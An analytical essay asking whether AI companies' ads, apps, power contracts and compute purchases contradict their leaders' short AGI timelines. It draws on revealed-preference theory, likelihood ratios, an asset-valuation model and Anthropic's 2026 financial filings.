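# Why long-horizon corporate investment may be rational even under short AGI timelines

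## The charge that AI companies do not act on their stated timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Leaders of the companies trying to build it mostly say it is a few years away, and OpenAI's president thinks his company has already achieved it. The same companies sell advertising, launch video apps, sign twenty-year electricity contracts, and buy less computing hardware than they seemingly would if they firmly believed AGI was imminent. Critics conclude that the leaders do not believe their own forecasts, or are less confident in them than they sound. Defenders say a company can expect AGI soon and still have good reasons for nearly all of these choices. Governments and investors cannot inspect a chief executive's beliefs, so they judge how seriously to take a forecast by looking at how the company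 spends its money.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. A short timeline puts most, though not necessarily all, of the probability on the next few years. For example, someone can think AGI is more likely than not by 2029 and still see a one-in-ten chance that it takes until the 2040s.

Compute means the chips, data centers and power that AI models need. Companies use it to train new models and to run finished ones for users, which is called inference and is the part customers pay for. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discussed this split with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He gave half and half as a stylized figure for the industry. He said a company first decides how much compute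 to buy, and customer demand then determines how much is left for training.

A company can build compute or rent it. Building requires capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. Renting often involves a take-or-pay commitment, a contract that requires the buyer to pay for agreed capacity even if it goes unused. Either way, the company has to commit early, because a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve. A company that places an order at the start of 2026 is therefore guessing what conditions will be in 2027 or 2028, and some of these leaders expect AGI around then.

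### Three versions of the charge

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a text-to-video model, and Sora, a social app for making and watching short AI-generated videos. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, took the app as a sign that OpenAI had lost faith in its own predictions. A company that still expected its technology to run much of the economy, he wrote that October, "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck selling ads" against fake clips of historical figures wrestling. He said the same of letting ChatGPT write erotica for adults, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested the week before. Newport contrasted these plans with Altman's earlier language, including a comparison of GPT-5's release to the first atomic bomb test. He argued that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars and then found the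 result impressive but not powerful enough to remake the world all at once.

The app was a poor example of seeking quick profit. By Newport's own account, the videos were expensive to produce, and OpenAI was charging for them by subscription, at $20 a month for up to 50 low-resolution clips. The advertising he objected to was still a prospect. But this does not answer his broader question of why a company on the verge of AGI would devote staff and compute to a video feed at all.

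Advertising followed within months. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would start testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, as Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the following week, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, about a social media joke that nobody whose business model is advertising can be anywhere close to AGI. Kantrowitz (2026) printed the reply in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Hassabis said he thought such choices were "tells" and that "actions speak louder than words". He asked of Altman and others who claimed that AGI was around the corner, "why would you bother with ads then?"

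Hassabis called this a reasonable question and did not press it further. He was also talking about a competitor to Google's Gemini assistant, and he said Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. He told Axios that same week that there was "nothing wrong with ads", which had paid for much of the consumer internet. His doubts in that interview were about trust, because people expect an assistant to work for them and nobody has quite worked out how ads fit with that. That worry would apply equally if AGI were fifty years away, so only his remark to Kantrowitz is relevant to what OpenAI's leaders believe.

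Patel made a different version of the charge a few weeks later. Anthropic had predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 there would be AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Yet Amodei had recently stressed in another interview that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel could not reconcile the two. He said that anyone who really expected the country of geniuses would want "as big a data center as you can get", because work at that level would be worth trillions of dollars.

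Patel estimated the gap between Anthropic's spending and Amodei's stated timelines. People earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, which gives a rough idea of what AI that could do their work might bring in. Patel thought that even on the slowest timeline Amodei had stated, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. He guessed that the company was instead heading for about 10 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2027 or 2028, at a cost near $100 billion a year. Amodei said the guess was too small and declined to give a figure.

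Amodei's other answer was about the industry as a whole. He estimated in his head that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this amount was roughly tripling every year, which would bring it to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. If the tripling holds, those sums are not absurdly far from the scale Patel had in mind. But they are totals for the whole industry, and Patel was asking about Anthropic.

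He also asked why Anthropic had told investors to expect profits starting in 2028. The geniuses are supposed to appear around then, so that is when reinvesting every spare dollar should bring the highest return.

Patel thought Anthropic's caution made good sense for someone who believes that AI worth trillions a year is about ten years away, but less sense for someone with Amodei's stated beliefs. He did not accuse Amodei of lying, or even of buying too little.

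Newport and Hassabis fault OpenAI for behaving like any consumer internet company with an ordinary future ahead of it, while Patel faults Anthropic for investing too little in the technology its chief executive says is coming. A company that sold no ads and bought modest amounts of compute would avoid Newport's criticism but not Patel's. The complaints are also in some tension, because a company that gave up its ordinary business to satisfy Newport would have less money to satisfy Patel. A twenty-year power contract is harder to classify because it looks like a plan for an ordinary future but is also spending on compute.

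### What the leaders have said about dates

Amodei has given the most explicit odds. He told Patel there was a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, and later in the conversation he raised that to 95% or more. He attributed the remaining uncertainty to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and to a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. His hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

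Taken literally, those numbers leave 40 to 45 percentage points for the period between the third year and the tenth, a large probability of a future in which Anthropic has to keep paying its bills. But in the same interview Amodei also claimed "very high conviction" of getting there within a few years, and said the technical forecast would not be off by much. The two descriptions are not quite consistent, and Patel's charge is much stronger against the more confident one.

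A month earlier, Amodei had told an audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he called on companies to slow down. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Neither remark revises the February odds, but both suggest that he has not become more relaxed about them.

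OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has moved from predicting advanced AI to claiming it has arrived. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. He expected systems that could reach new insights in 2026, and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might come in 2027. By January 2026, Kahn reported, Altman held that the world was already starting to slip past AGI. In July he claimed that the singularity, a loose name for the point where AI progress becomes too fast for humans to predict, had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

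Then, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. None of these statements included a probability.

Hassabis has shortened his timeline the most. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, and in a joint appearance with Amodei he gave it a 50% chance within the decade. In April he thought it very likely within five years. In May he still broadly expected it around 2030 but saw 2029 as possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. The April, June and October figures appear in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026),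 a report by the Chinese outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻). Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that he left the role in August, so he no longer ran the company when he gave the October estimate.

The earliest date in Hassabis's January range was 2031. Nine months later, the latest date in his range was 2029, close to Amodei's hunch in February. If the question about ads was fair at Davos, it is now also fair to ask it of the company Hassabis led, whose parent earns most of its money from advertising.

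These dates do not all refer to the same thing. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he means a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to invent something like general relativity, and he would add physical skill. Amodei's country of geniuses is a similarly high standard, and he told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if it existed. Brockman's definition is much less clear. At the Astra briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which led the technology columnist M.G. Siegler to conclude in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that AGI had become a marketing term.

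The strength of the charge depends on what AGI means. Newport's argument and the question about ads both depend on the assumption that AGI would make ordinary revenue irrelevant. That is at least plausible for a machine that can do what Einstein did, but it is hard to maintain for AGI in Brockman's sense, since OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days, much as it would any other model.

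Public statements are also imperfect evidence of private belief. Hassabis said at Google's developer conference in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and he later told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he chose them to make governments and economists prepare. He may well have meant every word, but a critic who compares a company's spending with its leader's speeches is relying on language chosen partly for effect.

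### The five replies

Amodei gave Patel early versions of the replies about revenue, delay and bankruptcy. Together with two others, they make up most of the defense:

- Revenue from ads, subscriptions and apps pays for the compute that building AGI requires.
- Rivals force the spending, because a company that holds back loses ground whatever its leaders think about dates.
- AGI may take years to earn large sums after it first works, so a company needs other income in the meantime and has to match its purchases to revenue.
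- Data centers, power plants and other capital may keep their value after AGI arrives, or even gain value, which would make long-lived assets worth buying on a short timeline.
- Leaders may be wrong about the date, and a company that stakes everything on an early one can go bankrupt if AGI comes late.

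## When spending is evidence of belief

Each of the five replies amounts to the claim that a leader who sincerely expects AGI soon could make the same choices as one who does not. To judge that claim, an outsider needs a rule for how far a company's spending should change their view of what its leaders believe. Hassabis implicitly relied on such a rule when he said that actions speak louder than words. He was inferring leaders' beliefs from their company's actions, which is a revealed-preference test. The term comes from economics, where the method has a long history and a well-known flaw.

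### Choices mix beliefs with preferences

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that person better off. Economists usually explained purchases by utility, or satisfaction, which few of them thought could be measured. Beck (2024) writes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson wanted to remove such unobservable things from economics and work from behavior alone. A shopper who could afford either of two baskets of groceries and takes the first has shown a preference for it. A long enough record of such choices limits what the shopper can buy at new prices without contradicting them.

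The shopper knows what is in the baskets, but a company that orders a data center does not know what it will earn, so the order depends on the company's forecast as well as on what it wants. Beck gives the example of Sam, who mistakes wasabi paste for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. Anyone who watched and concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict Sam's later meals poorly.

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the notion of revealed preference is so unclear that economists should abandon it. In a later chapter, *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he describes preferences as subjective states that determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Berneman illustrates this in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (2016) with an investor who buys one stock rather than another because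 she wants higher returns and believes this stock will provide them. With other beliefs, she would have bought something else. Given the right beliefs, any set of choices is consistent with any set of preferences.

Hausman accepts that someone who already knows a person's beliefs can infer their preferences from their choices. By the same reasoning, someone who already knows the preferences can infer the beliefs, which is what critics of the AI companies need to do. Patel in effect assumed that Anthropic wants as much as it can get of the trillions AGI would bring, then asked what AGI date its compute orders would fit. But two chief executives who both give even odds of AGI within three years will order different amounts if one fears bankruptcy more. A modest order alone therefore does not show whether a company doubts that AGI will come soon or fears ruin.

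Berneman objects to Hausman that beliefs and preferences together do not determine a choice. An investor who means to buy a soybean fund may buy a mutual fund by mistake or on impulse. This can happen more easily at a large company than with an individual, because many people shape what the company builds. A company may build a video app more because one product team is enthusiastic about it than because of the chief executive's forecast.

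Choices can also be deliberately misleading. The economist Amartya Sen, who wrote *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), was one of the theory's leading critics. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* credits him with observing that behavior can "reveal" something only if there is an inner state behind it. The behavior may still not express that state, since people sometimes act strategically or want to hide what they prefer. An AI company might likewise announce an enormous data center partly to impress investors or discourage a rival.

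Choices also depend on the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. If there were also an orange, she would take the apple, though her taste for apples would be the same. A company's decision about ads likewise depends on what other money it can get. Google's AI lab can more easily keep its assistant free of ads because its parent already sells many elsewhere.

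*Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) shows that even in a simple experiment, it can be hard to tell whether a choice reflects people's beliefs or their preferences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, who care either only about their own payoff or equally about both players', and who hold one of three sets of beliefs about how likely a low offer is to be accepted. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two that are entirely selfish but think a smaller offer is too likely to be refused.

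Manski described a related mistake in research on schooling. Suppose students ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree will raise their earnings, and an economist assumes they take it into account. The economist may then wrongly conclude from their choices that they do not care about earnings. Patel's argument could fail in the same way. If Amodei expects the country of geniuses soon but thinks the money will take years to follow, a modest order for compute fits his beliefs. Someone who assumes he expects the trillions at once would wrongly conclude from the order that he does not believe the date.

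Manski's remedy was to ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. Amodei's February odds are close to what Manski had in mind, although they mostly concern the date, and an outsider would also want odds on the revenue. The remedy is limited here because Manski largely assumes that people's answers match their beliefs, which is the point in dispute with AI executives.

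### The test as a likelihood ratio

An action that cannot prove what someone believes may still shift the odds. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the action if the stated belief is sincere, divided by the probability of the same action if it is not. An observer starts with some odds that the leader is sincere and multiplies them by the ratio:

odds of sincerity after the action = odds before × P(action if sincere) ÷ P(action if not sincere)

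Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders believe their own timeline, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also, for illustration, that a company would launch ads with probability 0.6 if its leaders were sincere and 0.8 if they were not. Seeing the company launch ads would then multiply the odds of sincerity by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 43%. An observer who started at 80% would end at 75%.

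On these numbers, running ads is weak evidence against sincerity. Refusing to run them would have been stronger evidence for it. The likelihood ratio would be 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2, which would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 67%.

Launching ads is stronger evidence of a leader's beliefs the more the two kinds of leader differ in how likely they are to do it. If both would launch ads with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. The same is true if both probabilities are 0.1, however strange the ads may look. In Manski's game, if the six types are equally common, two-thirds of the selfish proposers and two-thirds of the fair ones offer half, so an even offer is no evidence of fairness. An offer of only a quarter would show that the proposer is selfish, because only a selfish type makes it.

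Critics often consider only the top half of the ratio, which is how likely a sincere leader would be to take the action. Newport asked why a company on the verge of AGI would bother with a feed of short videos, and perhaps most such companies would not. But most companies that expect an ordinary future do not launch video feeds either. His argument works only if the second group is much more likely to launch one than the first. An observer who is 50% confident that a leader is sincere should drop to 9% only after an action that is ten times as likely from an insincere leader as from a sincere one. Selling most of a company's chips to pay a dividend might be such an action.

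The bottom half also depends on what an insincere leader actually believes. A chief executive who claims a three-year timeline is exaggerating if they privately expect AGI in ten years or never. But the one who expects it in ten years would still want a great deal of compute, and so would behave much more like a sincere believer. Patel had roughly this person in mind when he questioned Anthropic's caution. It is harder to tell this leader from a sincere one than to tell either from someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

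Weak evidence can accumulate. Three actions with a likelihood ratio of 0.75 each would take an observer from 50% to about 30%, but only if, for a leader of either kind, taking one action does not make the others more likely. Newport cited the video app, the prospect of ads and the plan to allow erotica, but all three may have come from a single decision to earn more from consumers. If so, they should count as little more than one action.

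Taking a job at an AI company is also only weak evidence that someone expects AGI soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4%. It uses a demanding definition, under which AI must do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and already be in use at scale. At the time, Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, working on AGI technology, and Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. They wrote that they were bullish enough on AI to invest their careers in it. Sanders had chosen to work alongside people who expected AGI soon, even though he thought transformative AGI within twenty years was very unlikely.

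### What a twenty-year asset is worth if AGI comes early

A power plant or a long contract has a price and an expected income, so we can do better than guess at the probabilities. A leader who believes in a short timeline should buy the asset if, on that timeline, it is worth more than it costs.

An asset that costs 100 and returns 12 a year for 20 years is a sound purchase if AGI never comes. At a discount rate of 8% a year, its income has a present value of about 9.98 times the annual return, or about 120.

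Now let AGI arrive at a hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that it comes, given that it has not come yet. The post-AGI payoff ratio, *m*, is the asset's yearly return after AGI divided by its yearly return before. If AGI makes the asset worthless, *m* is 0, and if AGI changes nothing, *m* is 1. With *R* for the yearly return before AGI, *r* for the discount rate and *T* for the asset's life, the value is:

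value = *R* × (*A* + *m* × *B*)

*A* = (1 − e^(−(*r* + *h*)*T*)) ÷ (*r* + *h*)

*B* = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ *r* − *A*

*A* is the expected number of discounted years before AGI. The chance that AGI has not arrived by year *t* is e^(−*ht*), and a dollar in year *t* is worth e^(−*rt*) today, so *A* is the product of the two, added up over the asset's life. *B* is the expected number of discounted years after AGI, which is the rest of the 9.98.

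At a hazard rate of 25% a year, *A* is about 3.03 and *B* about 6.95. If *m* is 0, the asset is worth 12 × 3.03, or about 36, and the buyer loses nearly two-thirds of the money. Critics of long contracts seem to have this calculation in mind. Each 0.1 added to *m* adds more than 8 to the value, and at an *m* of about 0.76 the asset is worth the 100 it cost.

A rate of 25% is also close to the estimates Amodei gave in February. It implies a 53% chance of AGI within three years and a 92% chance within ten. His hunch was 50% for one to three years, and his stated estimate for ten years was 90%. Other rates give the following results for the same asset.

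| Hazard rate per year | Chance of AGI within 3 years | Value if *m* = 0 | *m* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 104 | none |
| 5% | 14% | 85 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 26% | 65 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 53% | 36 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 78% | 21 | 0.80 |

As the hazard rate rises, the required *m* increases quickly at first and then hardly at all, and it never exceeds about 0.84 however soon AGI comes. Amodei's more confident remarks might correspond to the bottom row, but moving there from 25% raises the required *m* by only 0.04. If *m* is 1, the date of AGI has no effect on the asset's value. If *m* is above 1, the asset is worth more the sooner AGI is expected. With an *m* of 2 and a hazard rate of 25%, it is worth about 203, far more than if AGI never came.

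A twenty-year investment can therefore be rational even under a short timeline. Its value depends as much on what the asset would earn after AGI as on when AGI arrives, and those earnings depend largely on whether the things it supplies, such as electricity, stay scarce. The formula keeps the discount rate at 8% throughout, but higher interest rates after AGI would make later income worth less.

Assets with shorter lives are less exposed to what happens after AGI. Suppose a cluster of chips also costs 100 but lasts five years and returns 29 a year, so without AGI it is worth the same 120. At a hazard rate of 25%, it is worth about 71 even if *m* is 0, and it breaks even when *m* is about 0.60. Other things equal, a company whose leaders expect AGI soon and are unsure what will happen to capital afterwards should prefer chips to power plants.

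These values affect the likelihood ratio. A leader who thinks AGI is decades away will probably sign a good twenty-year power contract, and so will one who expects AGI in three years but believes *m* is close to 1. An outsider sees the same signed contract in both cases and usually does not know what the leader thinks about *m*.

Suppose an insincere leader signs with probability 0.9, and a sincere one signs with probability 0.9 if they think *m* is above 0.76 and 0.1 if they think it is below. If an observer considers these two views of *m* equally likely, they should put the chance that a sincere leader signs at 0.5. The ratio of the sincere leader's chance of signing to the insincere leader's is then 0.56, and seeing the leader sign lowers the observer's probability that the leader is sincere from 50% to 36%. If the observer is 90% sure that a sincere leader would think *m* is above 0.76,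 that probability drops only to 48%.

### Company investment as a forecast

Investment can also count in the leaders' favor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) is a review of methods for predicting AGI, written for the research organization RAND. Alongside surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute, it discusses what it calls the market weight signal, which treats the investments of the large technology companies as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar firms were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, and according to the review, this "skin in the game" sets the current boom apart from earlier ones.

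They compare this spending with investment in the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules. The most ambitious single project of that era, a knowledge base named Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The difference is large, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets one project against the combined budgets of several of the world's largest companies. Those budgets also pay for things that would be useful without AGI, including cloud services and better advertising.

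The reviewers state several limits on treating spending as evidence of belief. The companies that invest most are often the ones with the boldest timelines, so their statements and budgets reinforce each other and should not count as independent confirmation. A company may also spend because it would be catastrophic for a competitor to reach AGI first, whatever it thinks about when AGI will arrive. And most of the money is held by a few very large companies that have few comparably attractive ways to invest it. Competition and a lack of alternatives both make heavy spending probable even from a company that does not expect AGI soon, which raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

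In their summary of the available signals, Sarma and colleagues nevertheless rate capital investment "high" for robustness and predictions of specific dates "low". Robustness here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts AGI. But a high rating for independence is hard to reconcile with their warning about circularity. They say investment shows "industry belief in near-term progress", which is a weaker claim than belief in near-term AGI. A company could justify a large data center even if it expected AI to become only a very good programmer.

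They add that forecasts can influence the events they predict. An optimistic forecast attracts money and talent, which may speed up development. For example, Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, became a target that the semiconductor industry organized itself to meet. If AGI arrives early partly because companies spent so much, that would not show that they believed the forecast when they signed the contracts.

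The review and the critics both judge belief by spending, but in opposite directions. Sarma and colleagues regard very large budgets as a sign of belief, while Patel regarded Anthropic's as too small for what Amodei professed to believe. Any explanation that weakens one inference must also be allowed to weaken the other. If rivalry would have forced Google to build the data centers anyway, a defender of the companies cannot also present those data centers as proof that Google's leaders expect AGI soon.

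### Where the five replies enter the test

The revenue reply mainly affects the numerator of the ratio. If ads pay for the compute that AGI requires, a sincere believer has a good reason to launch them, and the 0.6 in the earlier example should move toward 0.8. If the reply is right, a dollar earned before AGI also counts for more than a dollar in the asset formula, because it buys compute in the years that matter most. This strengthens the case for ads, which can pay back quickly, far more than the case for power plants. At a hazard rate of 25% and an *m* of 0, each dollar from the twenty-year asset would have to be worth about $2.75 to the company for the purchase to break even.

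Rivalry raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, because leaders would have to spend no matter when they expect AGI. It also leaves a company worse off if it doesn't invest. If holding back would cost it 30 in lost position, an asset worth 70 is worth buying for 100, and the required *m* falls from 0.76 to about 0.40.

A delay between AGI and its economic effects affects both *A* and *B*. Suppose the asset keeps earning its full 12 a year for five years after AGI arrives, and *m* applies only after that. With *m* at 0 and a hazard rate of 25%, the asset's value rises from 36 to 74, and it breaks even at an *m* of 0.57. The delay also makes a sincere leader more likely to place a modest order for compute, because the revenue to pay for a huge one would not arrive in time.

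The reply that capital keeps its value is a claim about *m* itself. It is the only one of the five replies under which a long-horizon asset can be worth more on a short timeline than on a long one.

Hedging replaces the single value of *h* with several. A leader might think there is a three-in-four chance that the hazard rate is 25% and a one-in-four chance that AGI won't arrive in the asset's lifetime. The asset is then worth about 57 if *m* is 0, and it breaks even when *m* is about 0.68. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive improves the case for a power contract, but less than a five-year delay does.

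The fear of bankruptcy in the same reply is a preference, so it does not appear in the formula, which only averages over outcomes. A company that could not survive losing 100 might sensibly turn down an asset worth 120. This fear makes it more likely that a sincere leader of Anthropic would order less compute than Patel expected, even with the same belief about the date.

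## Revenue as the means of buying compute

The simplest defense of ads, apps and subscriptions is that they pay for the compute that AGI requires. Newport mocked OpenAI for chasing a quick buck, but a company that needs billions of dollars of chips for its next model has to get the money from somewhere. How well this explains a particular product depends on how soon it earns money and how short of cash the company is.

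### How sales turn into compute

A company sells access to its current model. When sales grow quickly, investors buy its shares, lenders extend credit and cloud providers reserve capacity, so the company can secure compute for the next year or two. It uses part of that compute to train a better model, sells access to it, and then seeks more money from its investors on the basis of higher sales.

Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market in October 2026. It reported revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It listed infrastructure, operating costs and hiring among the possible uses of the proceeds from the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

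In the February interview with Patel, Amodei argued that an AI company that spent all its compute on training and served no customers would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign deals to buy more compute the following year. A company that stopped training would also fail, because customers would leave as its models fell behind. Anthropic's sales support the second point. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models six months old or less.

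Investors will evidently fund a few billion dollars of research on reputation alone. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Anthropic also relied on investors at first. By Amodei's account, its revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023. It spent $433 million on compute that year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. But the same analysis puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. At that rate, $3 billion would last less than a month, and no company has yet raised a hundred billion dollars on reputation alone.

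### Amodei's half-and-half model

Amodei illustrated the economics with invented numbers. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for inference and half for training. The inference brings in $150 billion of revenue, which leaves $50 billion after the compute bill, and Amodei counted this as profit.

If *C* is the compute bill, *f* the share that serves customers and *k* the revenue from each dollar of inference, then:

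profit = *C* × (*k* × *f* − 1)

In his example *k* is 3, so the company breaks even when customers use a third of its compute. It has to choose *C* a year or two ahead, but demand determines *f*. If customers want 70% of the compute, revenue is $210 billion and profit is $110 billion, but only $30 billion of compute remains for research. If they want 30%, the company loses $10 billion and has $70 billion of compute for research. This is why Amodei said that a company profits when it has underestimated demand and loses money when it has overestimated it.

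Patel suspected that Anthropic was forecasting profits for 2028 because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei denied this and said the forecast was the company's best attempt to predict something very uncertain. Anthropic could even be profitable in 2026, he said, if revenue grew fast enough. He also rejected the usual picture of a startup that invests for years, then becomes profitable and stays that way. He argued that a company that predicted demand perfectly would make a profit every year while still spending about half its compute on research.

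Patel replied that Amodei was treating the half spent on training as a constant. He argued that if AI progress is fast and more compute makes it faster, a company should put more than half into training and forgo the profit. Amodei answered that research has roughly logarithmic returns, so each doubling of compute yields about the same improvement. Raising training spending from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies training compute by 1.4, or about half a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Amodei thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on inference or on hiring engineers.

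In his example, moving $20 billion of compute from inference to training costs the company $60 billion of revenue if customers want the capacity. That revenue could have paid for 60% of another year's compute at the same scale. A company that wants the most training compute over several years should therefore serve a lot of customers now.

Selling inference to raise money for compute only works if the money can buy working capacity before AGI arrives. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so a leader who was sure of AGI within twelve months would have little use for next year's revenue and should move the chips to training at once. A leader who expects AGI in three years has time for perhaps one or two more rounds of earning revenue and buying compute with it. Amodei's hunch of one to three years covers both cases, and his argument for selling so much inference is considerably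 better if AGI is three years away.

Patel also objected that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". The logarithm describes a model's performance, and revenue may follow a different curve. If each doubling of training compute also doubled what the finished model could earn, returns in dollars would not diminish. Amodei expected the country of geniuses to raise the industry's revenue from the low hundreds of billions to trillions within about two years, which implies that at some point a modest gain in ability is worth an enormous amount. He did not explain why a company approaching that point should hold its training budget near half. His best defense is probably that nobody knows where that point is, and a company could run out of money before reaching it.

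### What Anthropic's accounts show

Press reports of the prospectus gave two accounts of Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026 that cannot both be right as described. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes reported $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure, including what customers used.

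Companies often report the same costs twice, once by purpose, such as research or sales, and once by type, such as compute or pay. The $9.7 billion is probably the full cost of research, including researchers' pay, and the $8.945 billion is probably the cost of compute for all purposes. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists the $8.945 billion beside $3.15 billion for staff and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, which fits this explanation.

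It also fits the estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) that less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers. If the whole $2.4 billion was compute, serving customers took 27% of the bill. That would leave roughly $6.5 billion of compute for research. The remaining $3.2 billion of the research budget would be pay, data and other costs.

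In Amodei's model, half the compute serves customers, and each dollar spent on inference brings in $3 of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used only about a quarter of its compute to serve customers and earned nearly $7 for each dollar spent on inference. Its revenue exceeded its compute bill by $7.3 billion. But compute is the only cost in the model, and Anthropic's other costs came to $8 billion, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

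Patel had said that a company expecting fast progress should put more than half its compute into research and forgo the profit. Anthropic did almost exactly that in the six months that included his interview. It may not have planned to, since inference could have cost less than it expected, but the accounts contain little evidence that it was holding back research to increase earnings.

The quarterly results are a better test of the claim that profit reflects underestimated demand. In the second quarter, revenue grew by about 144% and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, after a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first. Amodei's model predicts this when demand exceeds the forecast. In the third quarter, revenue grew another 47% to $17 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

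Anthropic attributed that loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes this explanation from the amended prospectus. Without the non-cash donation charge, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out donations and stock-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%.

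Amodei's model doesn't include the short-term rentals. In the model, compute is fixed once the company has ordered it, so unexpected demand can only take chips away from research. In practice Anthropic could buy more compute at a higher price, so underestimating demand lowered its margin. Patel thought a believer in AGI would do roughly this, paying the higher price rather than accepting less compute. But an ordinary software company might do the same to avoid turning away customers, so it is only weak evidence of belief in AGI.

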